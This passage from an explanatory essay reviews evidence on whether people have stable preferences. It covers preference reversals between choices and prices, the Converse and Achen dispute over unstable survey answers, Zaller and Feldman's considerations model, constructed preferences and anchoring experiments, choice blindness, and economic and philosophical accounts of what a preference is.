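Noise around stable preferences can also explain Lichtenstein and Slovic's original result. Suppose 6% of people prefer the safer bet, always choose it, and price it higher 90% of the time. Another 4% prefer the riskier bet and always choose it and price it higher. The remaining 90% slightly prefer the riskier bet, but choose it only about half the time and price it higher 93% of the time. This population would choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and do the opposite in 3.1%, matching the rates in their first experiment. The original model of error could not fit the data because it gave everyone the same error rates.

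This population is hard to believe in, though, because nine tenths of it choose more or less at random. The students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average rating was 2.94, two thirds of the students never used the lowest rating, and the ratings were just as high for choices they later contradicted.

The second experiment provides a stronger objection. Across its 49 pairs, students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the riskier one had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safer one did. This difference in losses had no comparable effect on prices. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer one's, the more students priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but relative prize size had almost no relation to choices (−0.03). If choices and prices both reflected one underlying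 value, a feature that made a bet more valuable should have raised both its choice rate and its price. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the pairs differed in several features at once, but random error around one value doesn't predict this pattern.

### Comparing each person's choices and valuations

O'Donoghue and colleagues had choices and valuations from the same people, so they could test more than group rates. They first compared the sure amount in each choice with the average valuation of the alternative. People took the sure amount 65% of the time when it was higher and 36% of the time when it was lower, as one would expect if choices and valuations have something in common.

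A finer test looked at people whose valuation was almost exactly the amount on offer. Suppose people value a lottery at $20 on average, and one man values it at $14. His answer probably contains some error, and since most people value the lottery more highly, his true value is probably above $14. If he is offered a sure $14 instead, he should therefore pick the lottery more than half the time. But people in his position picked the safer option 55% of the time. For people whose valuations were above average, the same reasoning predicts mostly safe choices, and they picked the safer option 63% of the time.

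The most demanding test assumes that preferences and both kinds of noise follow bell curves. Each of the 84 groupings in the data had one valuation task and four or six related choices at different amounts. From those choices, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated the amount at which people would split 50–50 between the options. If preferences are stable, this amount should equal the average valuation. They rejected that equality in 65 groupings using one estimation method and 69 using another, or about 80%. This test is stricter than the one for group rates, which checks only whether two rates lie on the same side of 50%.

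The differences had no consistent direction overall. People were more cautious when choosing in 54% of groupings by one method and 48% by the other. But the direction depended on the kind of problem. When people compared a sure amount with a lottery, they tended to be more cautious in choices if the lottery had two outcomes and in valuations if it had three. When they compared two lotteries with two outcomes each, they weren't systematically more cautious in either format. So the lack of an overall direction doesn't mean that the differences were random, because format can have opposite effects on different kinds of problems.

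This result conflicts with the general belief that choosing makes people more cautious, but it doesn't directly test the explanation for the 1971 reversals. The recent studies collected valuations from lists of choices in which one amount changed from row to row. Someone filling in such a list doesn't have to come up with a price, so she has less reason to start from the prize and adjust downward.

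The assumptions about noise could also explain the rejections. If preferences follow a bell curve, the average valuation should equal the median. Across all the data, however, the median was $2.77 above the average, so the valuations were skewed. Skew can separate the average valuation from the amount at which choices split 50–50, even if nobody's preferences change. But some of the estimated differences were much larger than $2.77. By one method, a quarter were below about −$5 and a quarter were above about $6.

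Other assumptions could also fail. Noise may depend on what people prefer, as in the example with the safe and risky bets, or the same lapse of attention may affect both a person's choice and her valuation. Errors may not average to zero. O'Donoghue and colleagues suspect that framing biases answers in both formats, but their model leaves out this bias.

Other evidence suggests that the two formats measure something in common. If the bell-curve model is right, the correlation between the preferences behind people's choices and those behind their valuations was at least 0.31 to 0.42 in the middle half of the groupings. These are minimum estimates because noise lowers them. Such correlations could come from a shared ranking that each format distorts or from separate rankings that overlap.

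### Noise that produces a bias

So far, noise has meant errors that average out. Some economists argue that noise in how people perceive quantities can also shift their answers in one direction. Suppose a woman has a rough sense of what a bet is worth to her, but knows that bets like it are usually worth about $10. It makes sense for her to adjust her impression towards $10, and to adjust it more when it is less reliable.

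Suppose the bet's true value to her is $6. In an easy format, her estimate falls a tenth of the way from her impression to $10, so her estimates average $6.40. In a harder format, it falls halfway, and they average $8. If she can have $7 instead of the bet, she will usually prefer the money in the easy format and the bet in the harder one. Her preference depends on the format even though her errors of perception are symmetric and her value never changes.

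O'Donoghue and colleagues cite two such accounts from 2026. Bouchouicha and colleagues apply the idea to choices that people make one at a time or in a list, and Shubatt and Yang apply it to different kinds of valuation. Both report experiments that fit their accounts. On these accounts, the format systematically distorts a single stable value, so reversals are not plain random error. The accounts predict that the pull towards typical values will grow when a task gets harder or people have less time, and that it will raise the estimates of poor bets and lower those of good ones. The explanation would fail for any format that shifted answers away from typical values, or whose effect stayed the same however easy the task became.

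## Unstable survey answers: measurement error or no attitude

Preference reversals arise when people answer two different questions about the same options, but people also contradict themselves when an interviewer asks exactly the same question twice. Researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, asking questions such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

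In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse inferred from these interviews that many respondents had no opinion and picked an answer more or less at random. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, re-examined Converse's results and attributed them to vague questions instead.

### Fixed opinions and coin flips

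If people had been gradually changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did. Converse found that the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers just as well. He concluded that hardly anyone was changing their mind, and that some people had a fixed opinion and gave it every time while the rest answered at random.

Under Converse's model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must belong to the random group, so their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. Those who didn't switch are a mixture of people with fixed opinions and people in the random group who happened to pick the same side twice. On power and housing, the 1956 and 1958 answers correlated at 0.24, where 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means the first predicts the second perfectly. Given that figure, the model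 predicted that the 1958 and 1960 answers would correlate at 0 among the switchers and 0.47 among everyone else. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

Converse had chosen this question because he expected it to fit. It was abstract, and little had happened in those years to change an informed person's mind. Other questions fit less well, and he supposed a small third group had really changed sides on them.

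Converse also looked at people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard questions on that topic were much more stable, nearly as stable as party loyalty. The wording therefore seemed to work for people who cared about the subject. He estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion about power and housing.

### Fixed opinions and vague questions

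On Achen's account, people have real positions, but vague questions and answer options add random error to what they report. For example, a woman who wants the government to run power stations but leave house-building to private firms could reasonably answer the power and housing question either way, so she might say yes in 1956 and no in 1958 without changing her mind.

Error of this kind makes opinions look less stable than they are. If R is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people's positions, then

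observed correlation = R × correlation between true positions.

With only two rounds of interviews, or waves, a correlation of 0.24 could mean that people answer precisely but keep changing their minds, or that they never change their minds but answer very imprecisely. A third wave helps because real changes accumulate. If people's positions drift, and the drift in one period is unrelated to the drift in the next, the true correlation over four years is the product of the two true correlations over two years each. It follows that

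R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃,

where r₁₂ is the observed correlation between the first and second waves, and so on. On power and housing all three correlations were about 0.24, so R is 0.24 too, and the correlation between true positions is 0.24/0.24 = 1. A correction of this kind turns what looked like near-random answers into perfectly stable opinions. Achen's own estimates led him to a similar conclusion, that vague questions caused nearly all the inconsistency.

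The drawback is that the model attributes so much of the variation in answers to error, 76% if R is 0.24. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, note that error typically makes up half or more of the variation on attitude questions. They call it "an alternative name for 'unexplained variance'" and note that nobody had explained what it consists of.

Answers to some questions are much more reliable. In *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, random error accounted for 23% of the variation in answers to issue questions, and the answer scale and people's tendency to agree had small effects. Another 76% of the variation was "valid", but this only means that it reflected something the answers had in common, which needn't be an opinion people held before the interview.

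### Why the same answers fit both models

Suppose 40% of people have fixed views on a yes-or-no question, half of them on each side, and the other 60% flip a coin every time. Everyone's answers in any two waves of the survey will correlate at 0.4. Suppose instead that everyone has a fixed view, with half on each side, but misreports it 18.4% of the time. The correlation is then (1 − 2 × 0.184)², which is also 0.4.

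A third wave doesn't help distinguish the two cases. In both, 55% of people give the same answer all three times, and the other 45% are equally likely to give their one differing answer in the first, second or third wave. Converse's test of the switchers also gives the same result in both cases, a correlation of 0 among switchers and 0.57 among everyone else. If a woman with a fixed view says yes and then no, one of her answers is an error, but we can't tell which, so her third answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Converse's respondents had more than two answers to choose from, so the two cases wouldn't match exactly for them. His most striking result is therefore much weaker evidence for non-attitudes than it seems.

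With four waves, the two models finally come apart.

| Answers over four waves | 40% fixed, 60% coin flips | Everyone fixed, 18.4% misreported |
|---|---|---|
| The same every time | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Three of one and one of the other | 30% | 42% |
| Two of each | 22.5% | 13.5% |

The share of people who always give the same answer differs by only three percentage points, which could easily go undetected in a survey of several hundred people. The other rows differ more, because people who answer by coin flip often give each answer twice.

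But this only tests a version of the measurement-error model in which everyone misreports equally often. Suppose 40% of people never misreport their view, while the other 60% also have a fixed view but misreport it half the time. The second group's answers would be indistinguishable from random ones, so the overall pattern would match Converse's model however many waves there were.

If vague wording were the only cause of unstable answers, it should affect informed and uninformed people about equally. According to Zaller and Feldman, early studies found no link between political awareness and stability, but later ones, which measured awareness with tests of political knowledge, found that more aware people's answers varied less at random. This fits Converse's account better, though informed people may also be better at working out what a vague question means.

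Converse acknowledged that someone who understands the question but is exactly torn between the two sides would also answer at random. A slight change in wording should tip that person to one side, whereas someone with no opinion would keep answering at random. He thought it absurd that one question would leave most people exactly torn and hardly anyone leaning slightly one way.

### Sampling from conflicting considerations

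Zaller and Feldman think being torn is normal, although usually not so evenly. In their model, people hold considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other, and most people have some on each side. When someone hears a question, a few of these come to mind, partly by chance and partly because she has thought about them recently. She bases her answer on their average.

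Suppose 80% of a woman's considerations favour the liberal side. If she bases her answer on one of them, picked at random, she will give the liberal answer 80% of the time. If she averages three independent ones, she will give it about 90% of the time. This may be why people who think more about politics give more stable answers.

The single-consideration case is mathematically identical to a fixed liberal view that she misreports 20% of the time. Even thousands of repeated answers would show only that she gives the liberal answer 80% of the time. To choose between the accounts, researchers need other evidence, such as what people were thinking when they answered.

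Zaller and Feldman collected this evidence in a 1987 survey. Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and to 360 of them again in June. They asked whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, how much it should spend on services, and whether it should give special help to black Americans. Half the respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half said what the main ideas in the question brought to mind before they answered it.

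Many people had considerations on both sides. Between 36% and 49% of those who explained their answers afterwards showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue, as did about three quarters of those who had to stop and think before answering. In May, one teacher strongly favoured more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education.

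People who made conflicting remarks about an issue also gave less stable answers. Among those who explained their answers afterwards, people whose remarks all pointed the same way in both interviews gave the same answer twice 87% to 96% of the time. People whose remarks were evenly balanced did so 50% to 59% of the time, although there were only 7 to 11 of them per issue.

This result is weaker than it looks. Someone who changes her answer for any reason will probably justify each answer, so her remarks will look conflicted even if they had nothing to do with the change. The people who spoke before answering provide a fairer test, and among them the relationship was weaker. Those with consistent remarks repeated their answer 73% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for those with balanced remarks. Zaller and Feldman attribute the weaker relationship to more frequent errors in classifying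 remarks in this half of the survey.

Another of their predictions failed. If unstable answers come from people considering too few of their own reasons, stopping to think should make answers more stable. But among the least politically aware, answers on job guarantees in the two interviews correlated at 0.45 for people who had to stop and think and 0.68 for those who didn't.

The comparison was not fair, because only the ordinary version explicitly let people say they had no interest in the issue. In that version, 38% of the least aware respondents gave no opinion, compared with 4% in the other. Those who did answer the ordinary version may therefore have had firmer views, as Converse would expect. Zaller and Feldman also suggest that giving reasons can bring an unrepresentative set of ideas to mind, a possibility psychologists have studied in laboratory experiments on how people construct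 preferences.

The best evidence for their model comes from format effects. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, the figure rose to 73%. One would expect such a shift if the first question brought fairness to mind. Neither random answers nor random error around a fixed opinion would produce a shift this large in one direction.

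The model also predicts that question order matters most to people with considerations on both sides. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by Tourangeau and colleagues in which earlier questions shifted the answers of people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important. The shifts ranged from 4 to 36 percentage points and averaged 19, while other people's answers did not change.

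People can still have values under the considerations model. The teacher apparently cared about schools and disliked big government, and may have done so for years, but seems to have lacked a settled way to combine the two into a position on spending. Zaller and Feldman also allow that some people, such as political activists, have considerations that all point the same way, and that the ordinary idea of a true attitude works well for them. Zaller later wrote that he still considered the sampling model sound, but that his book-length version had given too little weight to opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may not be able to express in a survey.

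### Averaging many questions

If unstable answers come from random error, the average of a person's answers to many related questions should be more stable than a single answer. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged answers within broad areas such as moral issues and the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable over time than single answers. Their stability rose steadily with the number of questions and could approach that of party loyalty. The averages also predicted presidential votes much better than single answers did.

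In the earlier example, suppose ten questions all measure the same fixed view, and the answers to each correlate at 0.4 between two waves. Averaging the ten answers leaves the variance due to people's views at 0.4 but cuts the variance due to error from 0.6 to 0.06, so the averages correlate at 0.4/0.46, or about 0.87.

However, Converse's model can give the same figure. If the same 40% of people hold consistent views on all ten questions and everyone else flips coins, the coin-flippers' averages are near the middle. Most of the differences between people then come from those with fixed views, and the averages again correlate at 0.87. So a high correlation across the whole population doesn't show that most people have a view.

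But if people's fixed views on the ten questions were unrelated, the averages would correlate at only 0.4, the same as single answers. So the gain that Ansolabehere and colleagues found is good evidence that many people's answers to related questions have something stable in common, such as a general leaning towards or against government. It is weaker evidence that they have a stable opinion on any one policy, which is what Converse was asking about.

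A stable average also doesn't require a single opinion. The woman with 80% liberal considerations would have a very stable average over many interviews, even if she had never combined her considerations into a view. Her average could also depend on the format. Suppose she has eight liberal considerations and two conservative ones, and an earlier question makes each conservative one five times as likely to come to mind. She will then give the liberal answer 8 times in 18, or 44% of the time instead of 80%, which moves her average from the liberal side to the conservative side.

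## Preferences constructed when the question is asked

The teacher who wanted more government spending in May and cuts in June seems to have worked out a position each time from whatever came to mind. Many psychologists think people often do this, and not only about politics. They call the result a constructed preference, one that a person forms while answering instead of retrieving it from memory. Slovic set out the case in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In a 2006 book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people building preferences on the spot from the available cues, even misleading ones.

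### The argument for construction

If people had a complete mental ranking of options, which Slovic calls a "master list", they could consult it to answer each question. Equivalent questions would then produce the same ranking, apart from noise.

The next premise is that people's answers change with the format, and too systematically for the differences to be noise. In one problem, people compared two road-safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives than programme Y but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% took X. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who wrote that X would match Y at a cost of $40 million, for example, would presumably reject X at its actual cost of $55 million. Only 4% of the answers in this format implied a preference for X. The gap is 63 percentage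 points, and O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate that symmetric noise around stable preferences can produce a gap of at most 50.

Slovic argues that the answers differ because each format prompts a different way of thinking. Someone making a choice looks for a good reason, and saving more lives is an easy one to defend. Someone filling in a missing cost has to trade lives against dollars. Similarly, naming a price in dollars draws attention to prizes in dollars. When experimenters replaced some of the money prizes in bets with things like a dinner for two, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

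He concludes that people build their answers with these strategies. This doesn't strictly follow, because people could have a stored ranking of the two programmes that one or both formats distort. The case for construction is that the strategies explain the answers without a stored ranking.

Slovic applies the thesis to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environmental policies, not to simple, familiar tastes such as whether someone likes coffee.

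### Building from stable ingredients or from nothing

The moderate form of the thesis is that people build some preferences from stable concerns. They may care about both lives and money however the road-safety question is asked, while the format changes how much weight they give each. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggests that people have many goals that can't be measured on one scale, so perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized".

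The strong form of this view is that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and preferences for a question to reveal. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater argues for it in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). On his account, the brain improvises beliefs, motives and preferences as they are needed, and people seem consistent largely because they draw on memories of their earlier improvisations.

Slovic opens with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." The third umpire's call makes the pitch a strike or a ball, but the ball had already crossed the plate at a certain height. The moderate form allows for similar facts about a person before the question is asked, but on the strong form, there are none.

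If the moderate form is right, researchers could better predict someone's answer in an untried format by knowing how much she cares about lives and money and which of them the format emphasises. If the strong form is right, they could use only her earlier answers.

### Query theory

Query theory describes one way a format could produce an answer. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed it to explain why people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. In their theory, people settle on a price by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as "Why would I want this?" and "Why wouldn't I?" The first question brings up more reasons, partly because attention runs out and partly because recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall the other. Sellers begin with the reasons for having the object, and buyers with the reasons against.

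Suppose a woman knows four reasons to want a mug and four reasons not to. She recalls all four on the side she considers first, but only two on the other. She starts from $5, adds $1 for each reason she recalls to want the mug, and subtracts $1 for each reason not to. If she considers the reasons to want it first as a seller and second as a buyer, she will ask $7 but offer only $3, even though she knows the same things about the mug both times.

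To test the theory, researchers ask people to list their thoughts as they decide on a price. They then score the order of the thoughts from 1 (all favourable ones first) to −1 (all unfavourable ones first). Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. Buyers also tended to have favourable thoughts earlier, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, but the tendency was weaker than in sellers.

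When researchers told people to start with the question they would normally leave until later, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared. This suggests that the order of the questions affects the price, rather than people listing thoughts to justify a price they had already settled on. But telling a seller to begin with a mug's faults may also hint that the mug isn't worth much.

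In Zaller and Feldman's model, chance helps decide which considerations come to mind, so some of the variation in answers averages out, whereas in query theory a given format shifts the answer in the same direction every time. Query theory is a moderate account of construction, because the reasons are in memory before anyone asks the question.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people would pay for ordinary products. They showed 55 business students six items that cost about $70 on average in shops. For each item, they asked whether the student would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, so a student whose number ended in 25 considered a price of $25. She then stated the most she would pay. Students knew that either answer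 could lead to a real purchase.

| Product | Average price, fifth of students with the lowest numbers | Average price, fifth with the highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth had only about 11 students, but the link between number and price was statistically significant for every product. Students with the highest numbers would pay more for the average wine than students with the lowest numbers would pay for the rare one. Yet more than 95% of students put a higher price on the keyboard than on the trackball, and on the rare wine than on the average one.

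Ariely and colleagues think people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would accept anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. A price of $25 is inside both ranges, so the ranges don't determine whether she should pay it. Her first answer is therefore arbitrary, but if she says yes for the average wine, she will also say yes for the rare one, and the prices she later names for both will be above $25.

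In the next experiments, students heard an unpleasant noise before saying how much they would have to be paid to listen to it, so they knew what they were pricing. In one experiment, 90 students first considered a payment based on three digits of their social security number. Some then priced the shortest noise first, and others started with the longest. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and the others asked for $5.76.

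| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Within each column, students asked for more money to hear longer noises, as they would if they knew what the noise was worth to them. But students who started with the shortest noise asked for about $2 more at every length. Orderly answers within one format therefore don't show that a value existed before the question, because people can make an arbitrary first answer and keep later ones consistent with it. As Ariely and colleagues point out, someone who accepted transitivity and remembered all her choices would never violate it.

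Choices can follow an orderly pattern even when no preferences underlie them. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that shoppers who pick at random from whatever they can afford will still buy less of a product, on average, when its price rises.

People need to remember their earlier answers to stay consistent with them. A language model that gets each question in a separate prompt can't see its earlier answers, so any consistency among them must come from something else, such as its training.

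Some of the students' values seem to have been unaffected. The 90 students also ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus and having a blood test, and their social security numbers had no detectable effect on its rank. Perhaps they had a stable dislike of the noise and were unsure only how to express it in money, much as people may be unsure what counts as seven out of ten.

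Ariely and colleagues reject this comparison because people know what else a dollar can buy. Someone who pays $56 for a keyboard gives up $56 worth of other things, so paying $16 or $56 implies very different rankings of the keyboard against those things. The researchers also found the effect without money, by having 59 people choose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. People who had first considered one minute of noise would listen for up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

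Later experimenters found much weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very little effect on the prices of ordinary goods and none on those of lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated one of the noise experiments and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. An arbitrary first answer could still produce an orderly set of prices, but the replications cast doubt on how often it does.

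### Whether experience reveals a preference

The economist Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to make preference reversals disappear, later argued that people have stable preferences but need to discover them. According to this discovered preference hypothesis, people may misunderstand an unfamiliar task or act impulsively. Their choices come closer to what they want when they have practice, feedback and real money at stake.

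The repeated markets that reduced preference reversals fit this hypothesis, but Slovic notes that they also penalised inconsistency harshly, and people can avoid a penalty by settling on any consistent ranking. A better test is whether people who start from different arbitrary numbers end up with the same values.

Ariely and colleagues ran this test with 132 people who priced the noise nine times. Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap did not close over the nine rounds.

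The researchers then ran auctions in groups of six to eight, where everyone could see the other bids. Some groups had first considered 10 cents and others $1. Bids within each group became more alike over time, but the 10-cent and $1 groups did not move towards each other. On average, the $1 groups earned 59 cents for each noise they listened to, and the 10-cent groups earned 8 cents. An observer who saw only one group might have thought its members were discovering what the noise was worth to them.

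Plott could reply that nine rounds in less than half an hour isn't enough experience. That may be right, but he would then have to say how much is enough, because otherwise no failure could count against the hypothesis. He also has to assume that people can tell from experience what they like. In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely and his co-authors question whether people always know if a familiar activity is pleasant.

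### Explaining choices they did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately 13% of the time, and at most 26% of the time if those who said afterwards that they had noticed are included. They were no better at noticing when the faces looked very different. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

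People were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, although a few still described the face they had originally picked.

*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports similar results for jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when one jam was cinnamon-apple and the other bitter grapefruit.

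For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A hidden slip of paper then peeled off the questionnaire, leaving some ratings next to statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that mass surveillance of email by governments should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters asked each person to read out and explain three answers, including two that had been reversed.

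People either corrected a reversal or said afterwards that they had suspected it in 44% of cases when the statements were general principles and 50% when they were current issues. Overall, 69% of people missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answer.

These experiments make people's explanations of their answers weaker evidence for stable values. If people explain choices they never made as fluently as choices they did make, a good explanation doesn't show that the reasons came before the answer.

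The experiments are much weaker evidence that people had no preference to begin with. To notice a swap, people have to remember their answer and trust that memory over what is in front of them. A man might pick the same face every time he saw the pair and still miss the swap. Researchers could test this by repeating the original choice and seeing whether he picks the same face. Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusion about what causes choice blindness and don't doubt that people can form specific intentions.

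The survey also suggests that some opinions are firmer than others. The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice its reversal, although they still missed 31% of reversals when their rating was at either end of the scale. But Hall and colleagues point out that stronger ratings also changed more. A 9 in effect became a 1, while a 6 became a 4, so the larger changes may have been easier to notice.

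Accepting a swap may even create a preference. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in earlier experiments came to like the swapped-in option more. But those experiments measured liking within seconds of the choice, and a preference that shifts after a swap could still have existed before it.

### Inherent preferences

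In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow* (2008), the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argues that researchers have overstated how much people construct their preferences. He accepts that construction happens, but he thinks much of the evidence for it reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute amounts and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparisons are available. The students' prices for wine fit this explanation well. They had little idea what either bottle was worth in dollars, but nearly all of them priced the better wine higher.

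Simonson believes people also have inherent preferences, meaning stable dispositions that exist before anyone tests them. In a reply, *The Synthesis of Preference* (2008), Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift give the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate. She may already have a liking for sweet things, which gives her a new preference for chocolate over broccoli as soon as she has tasted both.

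Kivetz and colleagues add that some of the best-known evidence for construction depends on stable preferences. For example, a shop can sell more of one camera by displaying a slightly worse one at the same price, but this works only if customers already prefer better cameras to worse ones. Hardly anyone disputes that customers have preferences of that kind. It is harder to say whether they have a settled view of how much extra a better camera is worth.

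Bettman, Luce and Payne replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They object that the idea of an "inherent" preference is unclear, and argue that constructed preferences can be stable too. Someone who builds her answer from the same ingredients in the same way will give the same answer, so a stable answer doesn't show that she retrieved it from memory.

There is some evidence that people have a stable baseline and construct temporary preferences around it. In one set of experiments, people choosing between options with several features came to place more value on the features that supported the option they were leaning towards. Six to eight weeks later, their preferences had returned almost to their original levels. When they chose again, their preferences shifted to support the new choice, whether or not it was the same as before.

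If a first choice had a lasting effect, as Ariely and colleagues propose, we would expect a smaller return to the baseline. Other researchers have reported constructed preferences that lasted for years, but *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* describes the findings on whether they last as contradictory.

Kivetz and colleagues want to combine the two kinds of preference in one model. They cite a formula from Tversky and Simonson,

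V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S),

where x is an option, S is the set of options on offer, v is the value of x regardless of the set, g is what the set adds or takes away, and θ is how much the set matters. Suppose a basic camera has a v of 6 and a better one has a v of 5. Adding an expensive third camera makes the better one look like a sensible compromise, which gives it a g of 3. If θ is 0.2, its total is 5.6 and the customer still prefers the basic camera. If θ is 0.5, its total is 6.5 and she switches.

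The formula allows for both inherent and constructed preferences, but Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is currently difficult to test which kind produced a particular choice. When Simonson took an immediate liking to a pillow in a shop, he may have had a dormant preference for it, or something in the shop may have influenced him without his noticing. A researcher can estimate g only from changes between the sets she tests, so she will count any influence that is the same in all of them as part of v. That influence will look like a stable value until she tests a set without it.

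## What would make a preference underlie the answers

Whether a preference underlies someone's answers depends on what a preference is. It could be a summary of her choices, a judgement about which option is better, or a disposition to choose in certain ways. She can have a preference in one of these senses but not in another.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which one group of students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. Another group got the mug for free and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same amounts. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who chose and $7.12 for those who had been given it.

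Suppose one woman behaves in both ways. When she doesn't own the mug, she chooses any amount above $3 over it. Once she owns it, she won't sell it for less than $7. Does she prefer the mug to $5?

### A summary of choices

On the as-if account, people choose as if they were consulting a ranking, and their "preferences" are shorthand for the pattern in their choices. In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, Clarke defends this as an account of what economists mean by preferences in their models, though he thinks everyday preferences are more than patterns of choice.

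In one of his examples, a drinks company finds that a man called Conor always picks the bundle with the higher score on

⅔ ln(cans of Coke) + ⅓ ln(cans of Pepsi).

Four Cokes and one Pepsi score 0.92 for Conor, and two of each score 0.69, so he takes the first bundle. Other customers follow the same formula with different weights. The company can predict Conor's choices from his weight of ⅔ on Coke without claiming anything about how much he desires it.

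On Clarke's definition, someone weakly prefers x to y (likes it at least as much) if there is some circumstance in which she would choose x when y was also available. The woman would keep the mug if offered $4 for it, but would choose $4 over the mug if she didn't own it, so the definition makes her indifferent between the two. For the same reason, it makes her indifferent between the mug and $6. But she would always take $6 over $4, and no single ranking can rank the mug equal to both. Taken strictly, then, the as-if account allows very little inconsistency, and she has no preference order.

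In practice, economists settle for approximate summaries of people's preferences. Clarke imagines a shopper, Adam, whose preferences vary with his mood. A model with fixed preferences, roughly the average of his changing ones, might still predict what he buys in a month. Clarke advises economists to accept such a model when they want to predict Adam's shopping and reject it when they want to describe his psychology. The amount of inconsistency they can accept therefore depends on which predictions they need.

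Even by this looser standard, the mug is a hard case. An economist who assigned it a value of $5 would mispredict the woman's choice in one format or the other for almost every offer between $3 and $7. Assigning a separate value for each format would predict all her choices, but it would mean giving up on a format-independent preference.

It's also unclear whether a preference that only summarises a person's answers can underlie them. A batting average describes a player's hits but doesn't cause them. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that preferences defined by behaviour can still explain choices causally, at least when many different mental processes could produce the same behaviour. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, think that preferences are real but unobserved, like electrons. If a preference is only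 a summary, an answer can depart from the usual pattern, but no further fact about the person would make that answer wrong.

### A considered judgement

The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a mental state. As Infante and colleagues explain, he holds that a person prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks is relevant to their value to her. He calls this a "total subjective comparative evaluation" and considers it more like a judgement than a feeling.

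On this account, people can give very inconsistent answers and still have a preference, because they may be distracted, impulsive or confused when they answer. But the judgement itself must be transitive and can't depend on things that ought to be irrelevant. Hausman accepts that sound reasoning may not always produce a ranking. If Jill has considered everything and still can't rank the options, she has no preference between them.

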